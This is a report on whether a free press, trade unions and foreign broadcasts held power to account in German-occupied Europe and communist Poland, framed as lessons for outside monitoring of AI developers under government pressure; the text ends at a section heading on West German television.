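# Do a free press, trade unions and foreign news keep power accountable under occupation or state capture? Evidence and lessons for monitoring AI developers

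## What it means for outside information to hold power to account

A free press, independent trade unions and foreign news organisations carry facts about powerful institutions to people those institutions do not control. Political writers usually count them among the checks on abuse, along with courts, elections and auditors. Under foreign occupation, or when rulers have taken over their own country's courts and agencies, the official checks stop working or start serving those in power, and these outside sources may be the only checks left. How much they achieve in those conditions is mainly a historical question, but it also matters to anyone who hopes to monitor the companies that build advanced AI, because a government might press such a company to conceal something.

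If courts and parliaments no longer restrain the people in power, does it help that outsiders can still find out what those people do and tell others? That depends both on whether outsiders can keep reporting and on whether anybody in power behaves differently because of what they report. The two are easy to confuse. A newspaper can print for years under a regime that ignores it, but a regime can also fear a newspaper enough to close it, so a short life may be a sign of influence.

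An external information channel is any route by which facts about an organisation reach people whom the organisation does not control, such as the press, unions, foreign media, leaks or outside inspectors. Such a channel survives only while it gathers and passes on facts that the ruler wants hidden, so a newspaper or union that keeps its name and offices but obeys the ruler does not count as surviving.

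### From misconduct to consequence

Accountability here means that people who can punish misconduct learn of it, and that they punish it or the wrongdoer expects them to. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines it more strictly as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum (such as a minister, a court or a journalist), the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Much of this definition applies here too. For Bovens, the possibility of a sanction, even if nobody uses it, distinguishes being held to account from volunteering information. The body that exposes misconduct also doesn't have to be the one that punishes it. Ombudsmen and audit offices mostly cannot enforce their findings, and they rely on a parliament to put pressure on the minister.

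This report drops the duty to explain from Bovens's definition of accountability. An occupying army owes the population no explanation, so requiring one would rule out accountability under occupation before we examined the evidence. "Sanction" also has to cover any damaging consequence for those in power, including lost office, prosecution, strikes, lost investment or sales, and penalties from abroad. Bovens counts bad publicity as a sanction, citing the former European commissioner Edith Cresson, whose public standing and career collapsed because of it.

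*An Interactionist View of Accountability*, a more recent treatment, *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, divides the relationship into explanation, judgement and consequence.

 That division begins at the point where an actor is already explaining itself. When the actor would rather hide, the sequence starts earlier:

1. Someone observes the misconduct.
2. The fact gets out to people whom the wrongdoer does not control.
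3. An audience believes it.
4. People in that audience learn that others know it too.
5. Someone with the means to do so imposes a sanction.

Suppose a battery factory drains acid into the river above a town. Its owner is the business partner of the environment minister, who picks the inspectors. They phone before each visit, so the factory shuts the valve that day, and if nobody else checks the outflow at night, the dumping goes unreported. A maintenance worker then sees the open valve and tells the local paper, but the paper depends on the ministry's advertising, so the editor drops the story. If a braver editor prints it, the ministry responds with clean results from its own laboratory, and the townspeople, who have no laboratory, must decide which account to believe. If they believe the worker, each family may still quietly buy bottled water, notice that the neighbours say nothing, and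 conclude that it would be alone in protesting. Even if the whole town protests, the factory keeps dumping acid, because the prosecutor owes his post to the minister and the army buys everything the factory makes.

If any step fails, the work before it is wasted and the later steps cannot happen. If each step had a four-in-five chance of succeeding once the previous one had succeeded, all five would succeed only about one time in three. The owner needs to block only one step and can choose the easiest one to block.

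A large customer can cancel an order on private knowledge alone. In a strike, boycott or protest, each person's risk falls as others join, so it matters a good deal whether people know that others know too. There is some evidence that censors understand this. *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2013) used social media posts from 1,382 Chinese websites, collected in the first half of 2011 before censors reached them and then checked repeatedly to see which had been removed. Censors targeted posts about events that could bring people together, such as protests, whether the writers supported the government or attacked it. Harsh criticism of the state and its leaders did not make a post more likely to be removed. King and colleagues interpret this as an effort to cut social ties before collective action begins. The posts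 are fifteen years old, however, and Chinese censors may have changed their priorities since.

Scholars of corruption disagree about how well exposure works when institutions are weak. According to *Transparency and Corruption*, a working paper on the role of a free press, a greater risk of exposure will change how elites behave only if the information is likely to spread widely and people are likely to process it and use it as grounds for sanctions. Schnell (2023), in *To Know Is To Act*, is more hopeful. Drawing on research from several disciplines, she finds that citizens react to news of corruption even in countries where institutions are weak and corruption is widespread. The two positions are closer than they look, because a public reaction shows that people believed the news but does not remove the powerful person on whom the prosecutor depends.

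### Occupation, capture and pressure on one company

Occupation is the simplest situation in which official checks fail. A foreign power controls a territory, and the occupier's superiors are in another country, where no vote or court inside the territory can hold them to account.

State capture leaves formal institutions standing. In the older of the term's two senses, private interests buy the state. Economists at the World Bank and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development developed this idea around 2000 to describe countries emerging from Soviet rule. *Seize the state, seize the day* (Hellman, Jones and Kaufmann, 2000) describes a "capture economy", in which some firms shape the rules to their advantage at considerable cost to society. *State Capture in Transition* (Hellman and Kaufmann, 2018), a submission to South Africa's inquiry into state capture, distinguishes state capture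 from administrative corruption. A firm commits administrative corruption when it bribes officials to bend how a rule is applied, and captures the state when it bribes them to write the rule in its favour.

The evidence came from a 1999 survey of nearly 4,000 firms in 22 countries, which asked managers whether private payments to officials in parliament, the executive, the courts, the central bank or political parties had directly affected their business. In high-capture countries, firms that bought influence this way grew more than twice as fast as other firms, while business as a whole grew at less than half the rate of firms in low-capture countries. At any given pace of economic reform, capture was also far less common where civil liberties were stronger. This correlation is consistent with a free press and free association preventing capture, but captors also have strong reasons to restrict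 both, so it doesn't establish which came first.

In the newer sense, a ruling group takes over the institutions for itself. Kaufmann (2024), in *State Capture Matters*, says scholars came to count state leaders, politicians and parties as captors, whereas his own early work had looked mainly at powerful private firms. Dávid-Barrett (2023), in *State capture and development*, calls this politics-led capture, but adds that most detailed case studies show political and economic elites blurring together. According to the research service GSDRC (2025), state capture is now generally understood as close collusion between the state, usually the executive, and a narrow group of wealthy outsiders. Saunders and Malone (2025), in *State Capture*, also allow for captors abroad, including other governments, which means a foreign government can capture a state without occupying it.

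How much outside information threatens those who capture a state depends partly on their motives. A firm may want only a contract or a favourable tariff. As Dávid-Barrett points out, political leaders who have stolen on a large scale face prosecution if they lose office, so they hold on to power partly to stay out of court and have more to fear from exposure. On her account, captors now commonly influence how policy is made and carried out, and also disable the courts, auditors, civil society and media that might hold them to account.

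A further difficulty is that much capture is legal. Hellman and Kaufmann observe that where captors shape the law, it may permit what they do. The battery factory's discharge might break no rule by the time the worker reports it. Saunders and Malone give a real example from Indonesia, where coal companies must supply a share of their output to the home market at a set price. The penalties for failing to do so are so low that it is easy to disobey, and one suggested reason is that the industry has captured the institutions that set them. "Misconduct" therefore has to include harm to the public for private or political advantage, even when it breaks no law.

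Pressure on a single company differs from state capture because the state still works more or less as it should, with contested elections and independent judges. But some part of the government uses orders, threats, contracts or informal requests to change what one company does or discloses. The people who could impose a sanction are still in their posts, but they may never hear of the pressure, and so cannot act on it, because the few employees who know the facts have been ordered to keep quiet or are afraid to speak. Under capture, the facts are often widely known, but the captors control the power to punish. A remedy for one of these problems may therefore do nothing for the other. More newspapers, for example, will not help a town where the minister controls the prosecutor.

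### What press, unions and foreign news contribute

The press supplies publicity. Schiffrin (2017), in *In the Service of Power*, compares the media to a regulator that works by providing information that can lead other people to act. Publication also helps create shared knowledge, since newspaper readers know that the paper has other readers, whereas someone who hears a rumour cannot tell how many others have heard it. Journalists have no sanction of their own beyond the damage that publicity does to reputations.

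Rulers can break this channel through media capture, which is control of news content through bribes, ownership, advertising, licences or threats, without open censorship. In Peru between 1990 and 2000, for instance, the government bribed the owners of television stations. *The Architecture of Media Capture* (Dragomir, 2026) identifies four instruments: control of the broadcasting regulator, control of public broadcasters, selective use of state money, and the purchase of outlets by owners loyal to the government. State money works without any explicit threat because editors see that colleagues who criticise the government lose state advertising, and they adjust their own coverage.

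Trade union members have inside knowledge because they work where the misconduct happens, and a worker with an organisation behind her runs less risk in speaking than she would alone. Unlike a newspaper, a union may be able both to witness an abuse and to punish it by stopping work. The threat of a strike is only as strong as the ruler's need for the work, though, and members whose wages depend on a battery factory may prefer that nobody checks whether it pollutes the river. The state can also capture a union by choosing or directing its leaders, after which the union no longer speaks or strikes for its members.

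Foreign news organisations reach an audience that the ruler cannot punish. That audience may include governments that can impose penalties, investors who can withdraw money and customers who can buy elsewhere. Foreign reports can also reach citizens by radio or the internet when their own newspapers don't carry the story. But foreign correspondents still need sources inside the country, and the ruler can punish those sources. Foreign readers may also have little interest in the misconduct, or may profit from it. Even a company that cares about its reputation abroad will weigh the damage against what it gains from misconduct. Economists have studied how Russian companies made this calculation between 1999 and 2002.

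### Survival, effect and the test of a case

Russia before 2022 gives good reason not to treat a newspaper's survival as proof that a government is restrained. By Dragomir's account, the Kremlin controlled the broadcasting regulator and the main television channels by the mid-2000s, but tolerated a few marginal outlets, including the newspaper *Novaya Gazeta*, the radio station Echo of Moscow and some specialist publications. These served as evidence of nominal pluralism, and their audiences were too small to threaten the official story. After the invasion of Ukraine, the authorities stopped tolerating even these outlets. Dragomir is judging their influence on national opinion, and an outlet with a small readership may still affect a single official or company.

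Four questions keep the two things apart in any given case. What survived? What did it reveal? Who acted on it? What changed?

A channel has survived if it still publishes facts that the ruler wants hidden. Counting outlets doesn't show this, because a captured media system can contain hundreds of them. The facts also have to be specific enough for somebody to act on, which general complaints about the government seldom are. The record should then name who acted and the sanction they imposed, such as a court's conviction, a strike by workers or a fund's sale of its shares. Public anger belongs in the record too, but it doesn't by itself penalize anyone.

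The hardest thing to establish is whether the information changed anything. A minister may resign after an exposé because rivals had already decided to drop him. Dávid-Barrett warns of a similar mistake in research on state capture, where researchers see who gained from a policy and infer that the winners must have arranged it. She wants evidence of the mechanism as well. The scale of the change also matters, since dismissing one factory manager may still leave the valve open.

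Deterrence also makes it hard to tell whether a channel works. If the factory owner keeps the valve shut because he expects exposure and punishment, the channel has worked, but no scandal emerges. No scandal emerges in a town where nobody dares to speak, either. The best available check is to compare conduct before and after a channel closes, or between similar places with and without one. Even that comparison can mislead, because rulers who close newspapers tend to increase their control over courts and unions at the same time.

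## German-occupied Europe, 1940–1945

German forces invaded Denmark and Norway on 9 April 1940 and the Netherlands on 10 May. All three countries had elected parliaments, independent newspapers and large trade unions. Hitler appointed one Reich commissioner for the Netherlands and another for Norway. Each ruled through the existing civil service and gave a growing role to a small local Nazi party. Denmark's king, cabinet and parliament continued to govern until August 1943, because the Germans wanted Danish food and preferred not to use troops to get it.

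### The legal press

On 16 May 1940, the day after the Dutch surrender, the German authorities summoned the editors-in-chief of every newspaper in the country. According to *The illegal press during World War II*, a history by the Dutch national library, editors could print nothing critical of the regime or harmful to the German war effort, and had to put reports from the German news agency and the military high command on the front page. Nobody would check their copy before it went to press, but a paper that broke the rules would get a friendly warning and, if it persisted, a temporary or permanent ban. Editors therefore had to judge the limits themselves, and most complied grudgingly to keep their businesses and staff going.

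The occupiers were mild because they hoped to convert the Dutch to National Socialism through newspapers that readers already trusted. They left most editors in their posts, but they immediately seized the papers of the social democratic publisher De Arbeiderspers and gave them to pro-German editors. Readers noticed, and the circulation of its daily *Het Volk* fell from 212,000 to 82,000 during 1940. KB judges the German press policy a failure on this evidence. It did fail to persuade the Dutch, but it still silenced the legal papers.

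In Norway the commissioner, Josef Terboven, dissolved every political party except Vidkun Quisling's Nasjonal Samling on 25 September 1940. A press directorate in one of the new ministries then sent editors instructions. In Denmark, German officials mostly took their demands to the Danish foreign ministry, whose press office told editors what to leave out. This censorship was harder to defy because a Danish editor who complied was obeying his own government, and Danes could still vote in a parliamentary election as late as March 1943. *Resistance in Europe*, a history on the French state remembrance site Chemins de mémoire, points out that anyone in Denmark who wanted to resist had to break with the country's own government and risked looking like a traitor.

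### Illegal newspapers

The first Dutch underground sheet, *Geuzenactie*, appeared on 15 May 1940, the day of the surrender. Bernard IJzerdraat wrote it by hand as a chain letter and called on its readers to resist. The Germans broke up his group that November, and on 13 March 1941 a firing squad shot eighteen men, including IJzerdraat and several of his associates.

Early illegal papers ran to a few dozen or a few hundred copies and carried mostly opinion, because anyone with a radio could still hear the news from London. In May 1943 the Germans ordered the Dutch to hand in their radios, and new Dutch papers then appeared to print news that their editors had secretly taken down from British broadcasts. About 120 underground publications had a combined circulation of just over 50,000 in 1941, and total circulation reached 450,000 by December 1943, according to Chemins de mémoire. KB counts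 more than 1,000 titles over the whole war. In Norway the Germans had already confiscated radios in August 1941, except those belonging to Nasjonal Samling members, according to WWII Norge's *August 1941*.

The largest papers, including *Het Parool*, *Trouw*, *Vrij Nederland* and the communist *De Waarheid*, each had several printing works and circulated nationwide. Bundles of papers on a train attracted attention, so a courier would often carry a single copy to another town, where helpers retyped and reprinted it. Some printers produced leaflets for the German army by day and illegal papers at night. One careless person could expose a chain of helpers. The Germans imprisoned 151 members of the *Vrij Nederland* organisation, 86 of whom were executed or died in concentration camps.

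Underground editors also had trouble establishing the truth. In July 1940 IJzerdraat's paper claimed that German planes had followed British bombers and deliberately dropped bombs on Dutch civilians so that Britain would be blamed. The story was false, but its author had no way to inspect the sites or question either air force. The Germans later tried to exploit such doubts by making prisoners at the Vught camp print forged issues of resistance papers. Little evidence survives of what the forgeries achieved. *De Gil*, a satirical magazine that pretended to mock both sides, lasted only 14 issues in 1944 because attentive readers soon saw that the Germans were behind it.

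An information channel survived in the Netherlands, despite terrible losses, and many people believed it. KB credits the illegal press with giving people hope and encouraging them to refuse the occupier's orders. These effects were real, but the readers of *Trouw* could not dismiss or prosecute a German official. They could hide people, withhold their cooperation or strike, and of these only a strike openly harmed the occupier.

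Elsewhere, Chemins de mémoire counts more than 300 underground titles in Norway, 538 in Denmark and 1,500 in Poland, yet calls the Danish figure a European record, so the counts probably use different definitions. The timing in Denmark is more informative. Underground publishing expanded there in 1943, the year the government that had backed the censored press stopped functioning.

### Captured unions and the strikes

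The occupiers took over the Dutch unions more openly than they took over the newspapers. In July 1940 the commissioner for the Netherlands, Arthur Seyss-Inquart, dismissed the entire council of the Dutch union movement and put H. J. Woudenberg in charge. United Press Association's *Control by Nazis* reported the news in New Zealand on 17 July. Woudenberg, who had run a fish-trading business and sat in parliament for the Dutch Nazi party, the NSB, took over the socialist federation, the NVV. The idea of a single union movement had some appeal there, which made it easier for officials to overlook how close they were coming to collaboration.

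The Protestant federation, the CNV, dissolved itself in July 1941 after the Germans decided to put an NSB member at its head, according to Oorlogsbronnen's *Christelijk Nationaal Vakverbond*. Its members lost their organisation, but the Germans could no longer use its name. The following spring Seyss-Inquart decreed a single Dutch Labour Front, again under Woudenberg. A satirical verse from the time, *They took the Roman Catholic Trade Union*, mocks him for founding a union that the workers refuse to join. The poet was not neutral, but the verse suggests that the change of control was no secret.

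Dutch workers went on strike against the occupation in February 1941 without the captured federation. German police had seized several hundred Jewish men on the streets of Amsterdam. The National WWII Museum puts the number at 425 and says that few survived. On 24 February, trade union representatives attended a meeting called by Communists, where two party members proposed a general strike. The next morning the trams stayed in their depots. The Forward's *How the 1941 Dutch February Strike turbocharged a growing resistance movement* quotes a historian who thinks this was a brilliant way to begin, because the whole city knew about the strike within 15 minutes. Workers could see that others had already stopped, sooner than they could have learned it from leaflets passed by hand.

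The strike spread to Haarlem, Hilversum, Utrecht and the towns along the Zaan, and lasted two days. German forces killed nine people, and over the next few days they arrested 300 communists, according to Joods Monument's *February Strike*, which also reports eighteen executions in retaliation. Those executed were probably the eighteen men who died with IJzerdraat, since that firing squad shot strikers as well as members of his group.

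Almost every step between misconduct and punishment succeeded in Amsterdam. The arrests took place in public, people believed what they saw, and tens of thousands went on strike together. But the Germans could end the strike by shooting people, and they were willing to accept far more disruption than a two-day stoppage for a policy they regarded as essential. The arrested men did not come back. According to The Left Berlin's *25-26 February 1941*, the Germans and their helpers deported 107,000 of the 140,000 Jews living in the Netherlands before the war. The strike changed German behaviour only for the worse, because afterwards the occupiers largely gave up trying to win the Dutch over and relied on terror.

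The takeover of LO, the Norwegian trade union federation, partly failed. On 28 September 1940 the authorities removed its acting chairman and pressed his deputy into resigning. They installed Jens Tangen, who led an internal opposition group, some of whose leading members were already negotiating with Quisling's party. Union board members had to sign a declaration of loyalty to the new leadership, and most treated it as a formality. In its own report on that year, *Melding 28. september 1940 til 10. september 1941*, LO admits that its bulletin then printed Nazi propaganda. LO blames its own collaborators, reasoning that the censors could not have ordered the propaganda while the authorities still wanted the unions to be "unpolitical".

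Members and local branches protested, and by late November Tangen had promised to work loyally with the rest of the leadership. LO compiled this account and had its reputation to protect, but the best evidence for it is a complaint from Erling Olsen, the pro-Nazi secretary whom Tangen's colleagues had isolated by December. That month, Olsen told a minister that the federation had slid back almost to its old condition.

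In May 1941 LO defied the occupiers again, joining 42 other organisations in a written protest to Terboven. He had six people arrested, including LO's deputy leader. In *Hva var Nasjonal Samlings planer med fagbevegelsen?*, a study of the Norwegian Nazis' plans for the unions, Langengen (1995) reports that more than 30,000 workers in the Oslo area spontaneously went on strike after the authorities imposed strict milk rationing on 8 September. Terboven declared a state of emergency two days later, and the Germans shot Viggo Hansteen, LO's legal adviser, and Rolf Wickstrøm, a shop steward, the same day. Pryser (1994) adds that courts gave 25 others harsh prison sentences within days.

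The evening before, the Germans had ordered Odd Fossum to take over LO. He was a shop assistant from a rural cooperative who had little union experience and ran Nasjonal Samling's workplace organisation. In the spring Fossum had argued against such a takeover, saying that union members would never see Nazis as their representatives. After the war he claimed that the Germans had threatened to dissolve LO if he refused. The new leadership kept the federation's name, recruited a former LO chairman to run its social department and, in March 1942, launched a weekly paper, *Norsk Arbeidsliv*. It had a modern design and an outspoken style, and 250,000 copies of the first issue went free to households in towns and industrial districts.

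Time's *Occupied Europe* reported the executions to American readers, but no foreign government could then punish Terboven for them.

Danish strikers had more leverage because the Germans stood to lose a cooperative government. The unions kept their own leaders, who joined the government in urging members to stay at work. But in August 1943, with Germany retreating on several fronts, strikes spread through provincial towns such as Odense, Esbjerg and Aalborg, and sabotage increased. On 28 August the Germans demanded that the government ban strikes and public meetings and introduce the death penalty for sabotage. It refused, and the next day the Germans declared martial law and the government stopped functioning.

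That ended an arrangement under which Danes had run their own country for Germany's benefit and at little expense to Germany. It also left Denmark's Jews without the protection that the government's presence had given them. About five weeks later German police set out to arrest them, but a German official leaked the plan, and most escaped by boat to Sweden. The leak brought no punishment for those behind the plan, but it warned people who still had time to act and could get to a neutral country.

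### What the BBC's broadcasts did

Foreign radio was the hardest channel for the occupiers to close, and Western governments later aimed stations at Poland and East Germany, also hoping to influence events there. Its effect is hard to measure because people who already oppose a regime are more likely to tune in. Gagliarducci, Onorato and colleagues (2020) addressed this problem in *War of the Waves*, which studies German-occupied Italy between 1943 and 1945.

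At night the BBC's medium-wave signal reached Italy by bouncing off the ionosphere, an electrically charged layer of the upper atmosphere. Sunspots alter that layer, so reception varied from month to month for reasons unrelated to the war, and by different amounts in different towns. The BBC's transmitters stayed the same throughout. Gagliarducci and colleagues used these sunspot-driven changes to predict signal strength for every municipality and month. They then compared each town with itself over time, after removing effects common to all of Italy in a given month.

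No record exists of how active the partisans were in each town, so the study instead counts episodes in which German or fascist forces killed at least one Italian in response to resistance. When the signal was one standard deviation stronger, the number of these episodes rose by almost three times the monthly average. This is a large relative increase from a low average. The underlying atlas lists about 5,500 episodes of all kinds across thousands of municipalities and almost two years, so most towns saw none in a typical month. Reprisals are also an imperfect measure of resistance, since the occupier chose when to carry them out.

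Gagliarducci and colleagues conclude that the BBC coordinated people who were already fighting and had no lasting effect on anyone's motivation to fight. Only the current month's reception mattered. The effect was stronger when a nearby city was close to liberation and weaker while Allied aircraft were bombing fixed German targets, which suggests that the BBC was warning partisans to stay away. Neither the fascist state radio nor the Allied stations in southern Italy, which mainly broadcast propaganda, had any visible effect. Exposure to the BBC during the war was also unrelated to how towns voted in 1946, though the researchers are less sure of this evidence.

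Lack of credibility does not explain this. A survey in Sicily in the autumn of 1943, after the Allies had taken the island, found that 61 per cent of respondents listened to the BBC, and British instructions for propaganda to Italy put facts first. But the broadcasts that most plausibly moved partisans to act were coded phrases such as "The hen laid an egg", which gave them military information, such as notice of supply drops, but did not expose misconduct.

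Inside Germany there were no partisan brigades to coordinate, so any effect had to come through what people believed. In *Bombs, Broadcasts and Resistance*, Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2020) measured resistance using the cases of almost 2,000 people tried for treason in 1943 and 1944, on charges ranging from defeatist remarks to plots against Hitler. To separate the effect of bombing from the reasons for choosing a target, they used the limited range of American bombers and day-to-day changes in wind, both of which affected where bombs fell. Doubling the tonnage dropped on a town raised new resistance cases by an estimated 4.8 per cent using wind and about 12 per cent using range.

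The BBC alone had very little effect on resistance. One standard deviation of better reception was associated with 0.32 per cent more resistance, and even that result is statistically weak. But doubling the bombing raised resistance by 8.3 per cent where reception was best, and had almost no effect where it was worst. Adena and colleagues suspect that the combination of broadcasts and bombing undermined belief in victory. Germans who heard from London that the war was going badly could see from the ruins around them that the BBC was telling the truth.

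The broadcasts also seem to have changed opinions in Germany. In a survey the Americans ran there in 1945, people in areas with better radio reception were more likely to say the Nazi government's information had been biased. Respondents had reason to please their conquerors, but this would distort the comparison only if the wish to please varied with reception. Adena and colleagues suggest that Italians may have been less affected because they had only about a million radio sets, compared with more than 16 million in Germany.

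Disbelief in the government did not bring it down. The secret police crushed organised opposition, and no mass uprising took place. Trial records cover only the resisters who were caught, many of whom died as a result. Better information had made some Germans more willing to take risks, but it gave them no institution through which to remove a leader.

### The reports from Poland

Publicity alone did not restrain the German government in 1942. In May of that year the Bund, a Jewish socialist party working underground in Warsaw, sent a report to London. It traced the killing of Jews from region to region, described the use of gas at Chełmno and estimated that 700,000 people were already dead. The BBC broadcast the main points in early June, and the *Daily Telegraph* published an account on 25 June. Less than a month later the Germans began deporting the Jews of Warsaw to the killing centre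 at Treblinka. By late September they had sent about 265,000 people there.

Jan Karski, a courier who had entered the Warsaw ghetto in disguise, brought more evidence to London in November. On 10 December the Polish government in exile sent the Allied governments a formal note on the extermination, which it also published as a booklet. A week later eleven Allied governments and de Gaulle's French National Committee jointly condemned the killing and promised to punish those responsible.

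Disbelief explains part of the failure. Many people remembered invented atrocity stories from the First World War, and some newspapers put the reports on inside pages. But the Allied governments had publicly accepted the central facts by 17 December, and the killing went on. The Allies were already blockading and bombing Germany, so they had few further penalties to threaten. A promise of trials could deter only people who expected to lose the war and who cared more about their own survival than about the killing. Some of those involved clearly did worry about evidence, but fear of exposure led them to hide the crime while continuing it. From 1942 a special SS unit dug up mass graves and burned the bodies.

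The information had more effect on the governments that received it, though little at first. British and American officials met in Bermuda in April 1943 to discuss refugees and offered very little. Szmul Zygielbojm, the Bund's representative in London, killed himself in May in protest at the world's inaction. In January 1944, officials at the United States Treasury compiled a report accusing the State Department of obstructing rescue and suppressing news of the murders. President Roosevelt, who faced pressure in Congress and an election that autumn, set up the War Refugee Board within days of hearing their case. Historians still disagree about how many people an earlier effort could have saved while Germany controlled the territory. After the war, courts convicted some of the organisers of the killing, which was possible only because Germany had been defeated militarily.

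Publicity came closest to stopping the deportation of Jews in Hungary in 1944. Germany had occupied the country in March but left its head of state, Miklós Horthy, in office, and the deportations depended on Hungarian police. Two prisoners who had escaped from Auschwitz dictated a detailed report on the camp, and Swiss newspapers published its contents in June. Roosevelt, the Pope and the King of Sweden appealed to Horthy, who had good reason to fear for himself if Germany lost. American aircraft also bombed Budapest on 2 July, and Horthy ordered the deportations to stop within days, so nobody can isolate the report's effect. By then about 437,000 people had been deported, but most of the Jews of Budapest, some 200,000, were still in the city.

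## Poland and East Germany: foreign broadcasts with and without an independent union

Communist parties under Soviet protection governed both Poland and East Germany from the late 1940s. They censored the newspapers, controlled the trade unions and could call on Soviet troops in a crisis. People in both countries could still follow foreign news in their own language, Poles by radio and East Germans by radio and television. For sixteen months in 1980 and 1981, Poland also had a trade union that the party did not control, and part of it carried on underground until 1989. East Germany had no such union. Comparing the two countries is therefore a rough test of whether foreign news achieves more when its audience has its own organisation.

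### How news of a strike travelled

Radio Free Europe, an American station in Munich, began its regular Polish service in 1952. The CIA funded it secretly until 1971, and Congress has funded it openly since. *Opium for the Masses* (Kern and Hainmueller 2009) describes such stations as surrogates for the free domestic radio their listeners lacked. The station interviewed Polish travellers to the West and estimated that more than half of Polish adults listened to it in the early 1980s. Travellers were not typical Poles, so this estimate is rough.

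A station in Munich could report on a Polish factory only if somebody inside the factory told it what was happening. This became easier after June 1976, when workers in Radom and at the Ursus tractor plant near Warsaw went on strike against price rises and the police beat and jailed many of them. Intellectuals formed the Workers' Defence Committee, or KOR, to help the workers pay fines and get lawyers. KOR's members published their names, addresses and telephone numbers, so people with information knew where to take it. From 1977 its supporters also printed *Robotnik* ("The Worker"), an illegal paper for factories, and in 1978 activists in Gdańsk founded a small illegal union committee.

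In July 1980 the government raised meat prices, and strikes broke out in one plant after another. Officials tried to settle each strike with a local pay rise while the newspapers kept quiet. The news got past them by this route:

1. A worker telephoned the Warsaw flat of Jacek Kuroń, one of KOR's founders, or sent somebody there with a report.
2. Kuroń and his helpers passed it to Western correspondents and to Polish exiles abroad.
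3. Radio Free Europe and the BBC read it out in Polish.
4. Workers elsewhere learned what the strikers had demanded and what the managers had conceded.
5. Some of them stopped work and asked for the same, and their strike supplied the next report.

Managers had granted the pay rises to end strikes, but workers at other factories heard about each rise on the broadcasts and made it their opening demand. Listeners also knew that workers all over the country were hearing the same bulletin. The radio's role in spreading the strikes is harder to isolate than the BBC's effect in wartime Italy, because workers also carried the news along railway lines and between sister plants.

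On 14 August workers at the Lenin Shipyard in Gdańsk stopped work after managers dismissed Anna Walentynowicz, a crane operator who belonged to the illegal union committee. Two days later the director offered a pay rise and many strikers began to leave. Others persuaded them to stay in support of smaller workplaces that had won nothing, and a joint committee soon represented several hundred enterprises. The government cut the telephone lines to Gdańsk and detained Kuroń, but couriers and foreign journalists still got reports out. On 31 August the government signed an agreement that accepted the right to strike and unions independent of the party. Ministers had reason to avoid force, because in December 1970 troops had shot protesting workers on the same coast and the party leader had lost his post within days.

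### Solidarity in the open

The new union, Solidarity, won legal registration in November 1980 after threatening another strike over a clause a judge had inserted into its statutes. Within a year it had nearly ten million members in a country of about 36 million. It also published a legal weekly with a print run of half a million copies, although the state censor still read each issue.

Solidarity could now publicise an abuse and strike over it. In March 1981 police beat several of its activists in Bydgoszcz. The union spread the news through its own printing shops and telex machines, and on 27 March millions of people stopped work for four hours. The government conceded that the police action had gone against its promise to settle disputes by negotiation, and soon afterwards it let private farmers register a union. But it did not put the policemen on trial. A general strike might have forced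 it to, but Solidarity's leaders called the strike off, partly because they feared a Soviet invasion.

General Wojciech Jaruzelski imposed martial law on 13 December 1981. Soldiers occupied the streets, telephones stopped working across the country and police interned about 5,000 people within days. Riot police shot nine strikers dead at the Wujek coal mine. The last strikes ended before the new year. Radio Free Europe kept broadcasting through heavier jamming, so Poles learned about Wujek, but they could no longer do much about it. In October 1982 parliament dissolved Solidarity, and the government built a new union federation under its supervision.

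### What survived underground

Solidarity's publishing survived far better than its power to strike. Leaders in hiding formed a national committee in April 1982, but few workplaces joined the protest strike they called for 10 November. Printers and editors produced well over a thousand underground periodicals during the 1980s, though many were short-lived. The best known, *Tygodnik Mazowsze*, came out almost every week from February 1982 until 1989. Its print runs were in the tens of thousands, and most accounts put the peak at about 80,000. Its editors sent each issue to several printing shops, so a single police raid could not stop it. Foreign stations then read articles on air to people who would never have seen a copy.

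Activists also ran a secret radio transmitter in Warsaw from April 1982. In one early broadcast they asked listeners to flick their lights on and off, and residents could see from their windows how many neighbours were listening.

Much of the equipment came from abroad. Swedish, French and other European unions sent printing machines and ink, some of it hidden in relief shipments. The American union federation AFL-CIO raised money from its members and later passed on grants from Congress, and the CIA ran its own secret programme. A Solidarity office in Brussels coordinated much of the aid. The government called the underground a tool of foreign powers, and the foreign money made that charge more plausible. But Poles chose what to print, and they could check foreign reports about their own factories.

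Publicity led to the conviction of secret police officers over a murder, which was very unusual in the Soviet bloc. In October 1984 three officers abducted and killed Jerzy Popiełuszko, a priest who preached in support of Solidarity. His driver had jumped from the moving car and raised the alarm, so parishes and foreign radio stations were already asking about the priest before anybody found his body. Hundreds of thousands came to the funeral. A court sentenced the three men and a superior to between 14 and 25 years in prison. Jaruzelski may also have welcomed the chance to discipline the security service. The state later shortened the sentences, and nobody has established whether the order to kill Popiełuszko came from higher up.

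### Why the government negotiated

Poland had two waves of strikes in 1988, led largely by workers too young to have been active in 1980. On 31 August the interior minister met Lech Wałęsa, Solidarity's chairman, who then persuaded the strikers to return to work. Round Table talks ran from February to April 1989 and produced an agreement to legalise the union again and hold a partly free election. In June Solidarity's candidates won every seat open to them in the lower house and 99 of the 100 in the new senate. By September a non-communist prime minister led Poland's government.

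How much the union contributed is disputable, because Soviet policy changed at the same time. In 1981 Polish leaders had to consider that the Soviet Union might invade if they gave way. By 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev was encouraging reform and plainly did not want to send troops. This change explains the timing better than anything inside Poland does, since the underground had existed for years without winning recognition. But it doesn't explain why the Polish party negotiated while East Germany's leaders, who faced the same change in Moscow, refused.

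Poland's rulers had reason to hurry because the country owed Western creditors nearly 40 billion dollars and they could not raise prices without provoking strikes. After martial law was imposed, the United States had also suspended credits and trade privileges and blocked Poland's entry to the International Monetary Fund. It demanded an end to martial law, the release of political prisoners and talks with Solidarity and the Church. The government freed almost all the remaining prisoners in September 1986, and the United States lifted its last sanctions five months later, although the talks with Solidarity had not begun. The sanctions probably helped to free prisoners, but they ended before the union was legal again.

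The Catholic Church let the opposition use its buildings and gave it money and protection. The crowds at Pope John Paul II's 1979 visit also showed Poles how many of them there were. In the 1980s bishops carried messages between the government and Solidarity, and often urged the union to be cautious. But the Church could not call or end a miners' strike.

Wałęsa could at least attempt both, which made him worth talking to. But Hungary's communists also negotiated their way out of power in 1989, with opposition groups that had no mass union behind them. The Hungarians had watched Poland go first, so their case is not wholly separate, but it rules out the claim that only a union could make a Soviet-bloc government negotiate. In Poland the union gave the government a negotiating partner whom the strikers recognised, and it probably explains the form the settlement took.

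### West German television and contentment

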